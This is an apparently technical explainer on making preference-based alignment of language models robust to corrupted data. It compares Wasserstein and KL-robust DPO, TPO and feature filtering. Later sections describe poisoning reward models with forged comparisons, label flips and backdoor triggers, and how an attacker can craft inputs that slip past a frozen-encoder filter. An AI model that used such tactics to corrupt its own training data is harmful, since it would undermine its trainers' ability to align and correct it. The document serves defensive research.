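Wasserstein-robust preference optimisation picks the policy with the lowest worst-case loss over every dataset within a Wasserstein distance ρ of the recorded one. These datasets form a Wasserstein ball of radius ρ. The Wasserstein distance between two datasets is the least movement of points needed to turn one into the other.

Searching all those datasets is impractical. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* approximates the search by adding a penalty to the DPO loss. The penalty is ρ times the root mean square length of the loss's gradient with respect to the data. For a linear reward with fixed labels, it becomes

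ρ·‖θ‖·√(average of (1 − P)²)

where P is the probability the model gives to the recorded choice. In the clean example of 100 comparisons, ρ = 0.1 reduces the fitted weight from 0.995 to about 0.79. The learner gives up some of the weight in case the feature differences are slightly wrong.

This works for a sensor that shifts every comparison a little, but not for a few gross forgeries. In the example with one forged x = −50, restoring that value to 1 moves 1% of the data by 51. The distance is the root mean square of the movements, 51·√0.01 = 5.1. A ball large enough to contain the honest data therefore also contains datasets in which every x has moved by 5.1, far more than the honest value of 1. The best worst-case fit is then θ = 0, which means no preference between trajectories.

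The method's theorem assumes fixed features and a simple class of policies. It bounds the distance between the fitted weights and the weights the robust method would choose with unlimited data from the same source. If the source is corrupted, those weights may not reflect people's preferences. The bound shrinks as n^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times for ordinary DPO.

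In one experiment, the Wasserstein method raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's score on following instructions from 0.55 to 0.62 but lowered its mathematics score from 0.08 to 0.06. The experiments trained models on one set of preferences and tested them on other objectives or tasks, but didn't corrupt features.

The same paper proposes a second method, based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives more weight to comparisons with a high loss. That could be dangerous with forged data, because trimming would remove those same comparisons. The weight is proportional to exp(loss/τ), so a smaller τ strengthens the effect. Suppose one of the 100 comparisons has a forged x = −20 and the current θ is 0.995. With τ = 5, the forged comparison's share of the total weight rises from 1% to about 32%. The experiments used much smaller values of τ, 0.1 or less.

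*TPO* (2026) allows for changes to both prompts and labels. It perturbs the prompt's embedding and keeps the two responses fixed. In a linear reward, prompt features cancel when the two responses are compared, so perturbing the prompt could matter only for a network that combines prompt and response.

Its treatment of labels penalises large positive margins, where the margin m is the model's reward difference in favour of the recorded choice. Flipping a label raises the loss by m, so allowing flips with probability ρ adds ρ·m to the loss when m is positive. The loss is then lowest at m = ln((1 − ρ)/ρ), or about 2.2 for ρ = 0.1, whereas ordinary DPO can keep increasing the margin. This guards against some wrong labels, but not against forged response features.

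### Filtering with a frozen encoder

A trainer could keep φ fixed, filter its feature vectors and fit a linear reward on top. The reward step would then match the setting that Mandal and colleagues assume in their proofs. The studies above don't show whether this would work for a language model, because none of them filtered corrupted training comparisons this way.

The number of features is the main obstacle. Llama-3.1-8B's hidden state has 4,096 entries. With uniform coverage and feature differences rescaled to length at most 1, the coverage condition allows at most about one in 20,000 comparisons to be corrupted. Estimating the covariance to within 5% would take roughly 1.6 million clean pairs.

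Reducing the features to 50 combinations chosen from clean data would raise the permitted corruption to 0.4% and cut the number of clean pairs to about 20,000. The reward could no longer use the discarded directions, which might include what people care about.

Classifiers may also fail to detect the corruption from raw hidden states. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* trained classifiers to distinguish original pairs of answers from paraphrased pairs that had reversed a reward model's preference. On Anthropic's harmlessness data, classifiers using raw hidden states were right 51% to 56% of the time across four reward models, little better than chance. On a dataset about truthfulness, they were right 68% to 82% of the time.

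Sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a hidden state as a longer list of features, most of them zero, did much better. With these features, classifier accuracy rose to 92–95% on the harmlessness data and from 54% to 93% at detecting the backdoor trigger. But the classifiers learned from labelled examples of each kind of perturbation, which a trainer facing an unknown attack doesn't have. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, so the classifiers may also have learned to recognise its style. The longer list of features also makes the coverage condition harder to meet.

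The same features helped repair reward models after training. In the poisoned model, suppressing the features most associated with the trigger restored 95% of the preferences that the trigger had reversed on the harmlessness data, while a learned correction to the score restored only 21%. For a Llama-based reward model, the learned correction restored 81% of the preferences reversed by added phrases such as safety warnings, but only 21% of those reversed by paraphrases. These repairs don't remove corrupted comparisons from the training data.

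An attacker who knows the frozen encoder can calculate φ before submitting an input and edit the input until its vector looks ordinary. BadReward used this approach to give a harmless-looking image the features of a different one. The attacker can also stay just inside the filter's limit. In the 100-comparison example, if the filter allows vectors up to length 3, 12 forged comparisons with x = −3 are enough to reverse the sign of θ, which is half the number of label flips needed to do the same.

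Keeping the encoder secret makes such calculations harder, but it doesn't stop label flips, and an attacker who can see reward scores may still find weaknesses by trial and error, as Zhang and colleagues did.

If the trainer resumes training φ after filtering, the filter's guarantee no longer applies to the new features. As a precaution, the trainer can keep the linear reward fitted on the frozen features and compare its rankings with those of the fully trained network. Disagreements don't show which model is wrong, but they give the trainer a short list of comparisons for people to judge again.
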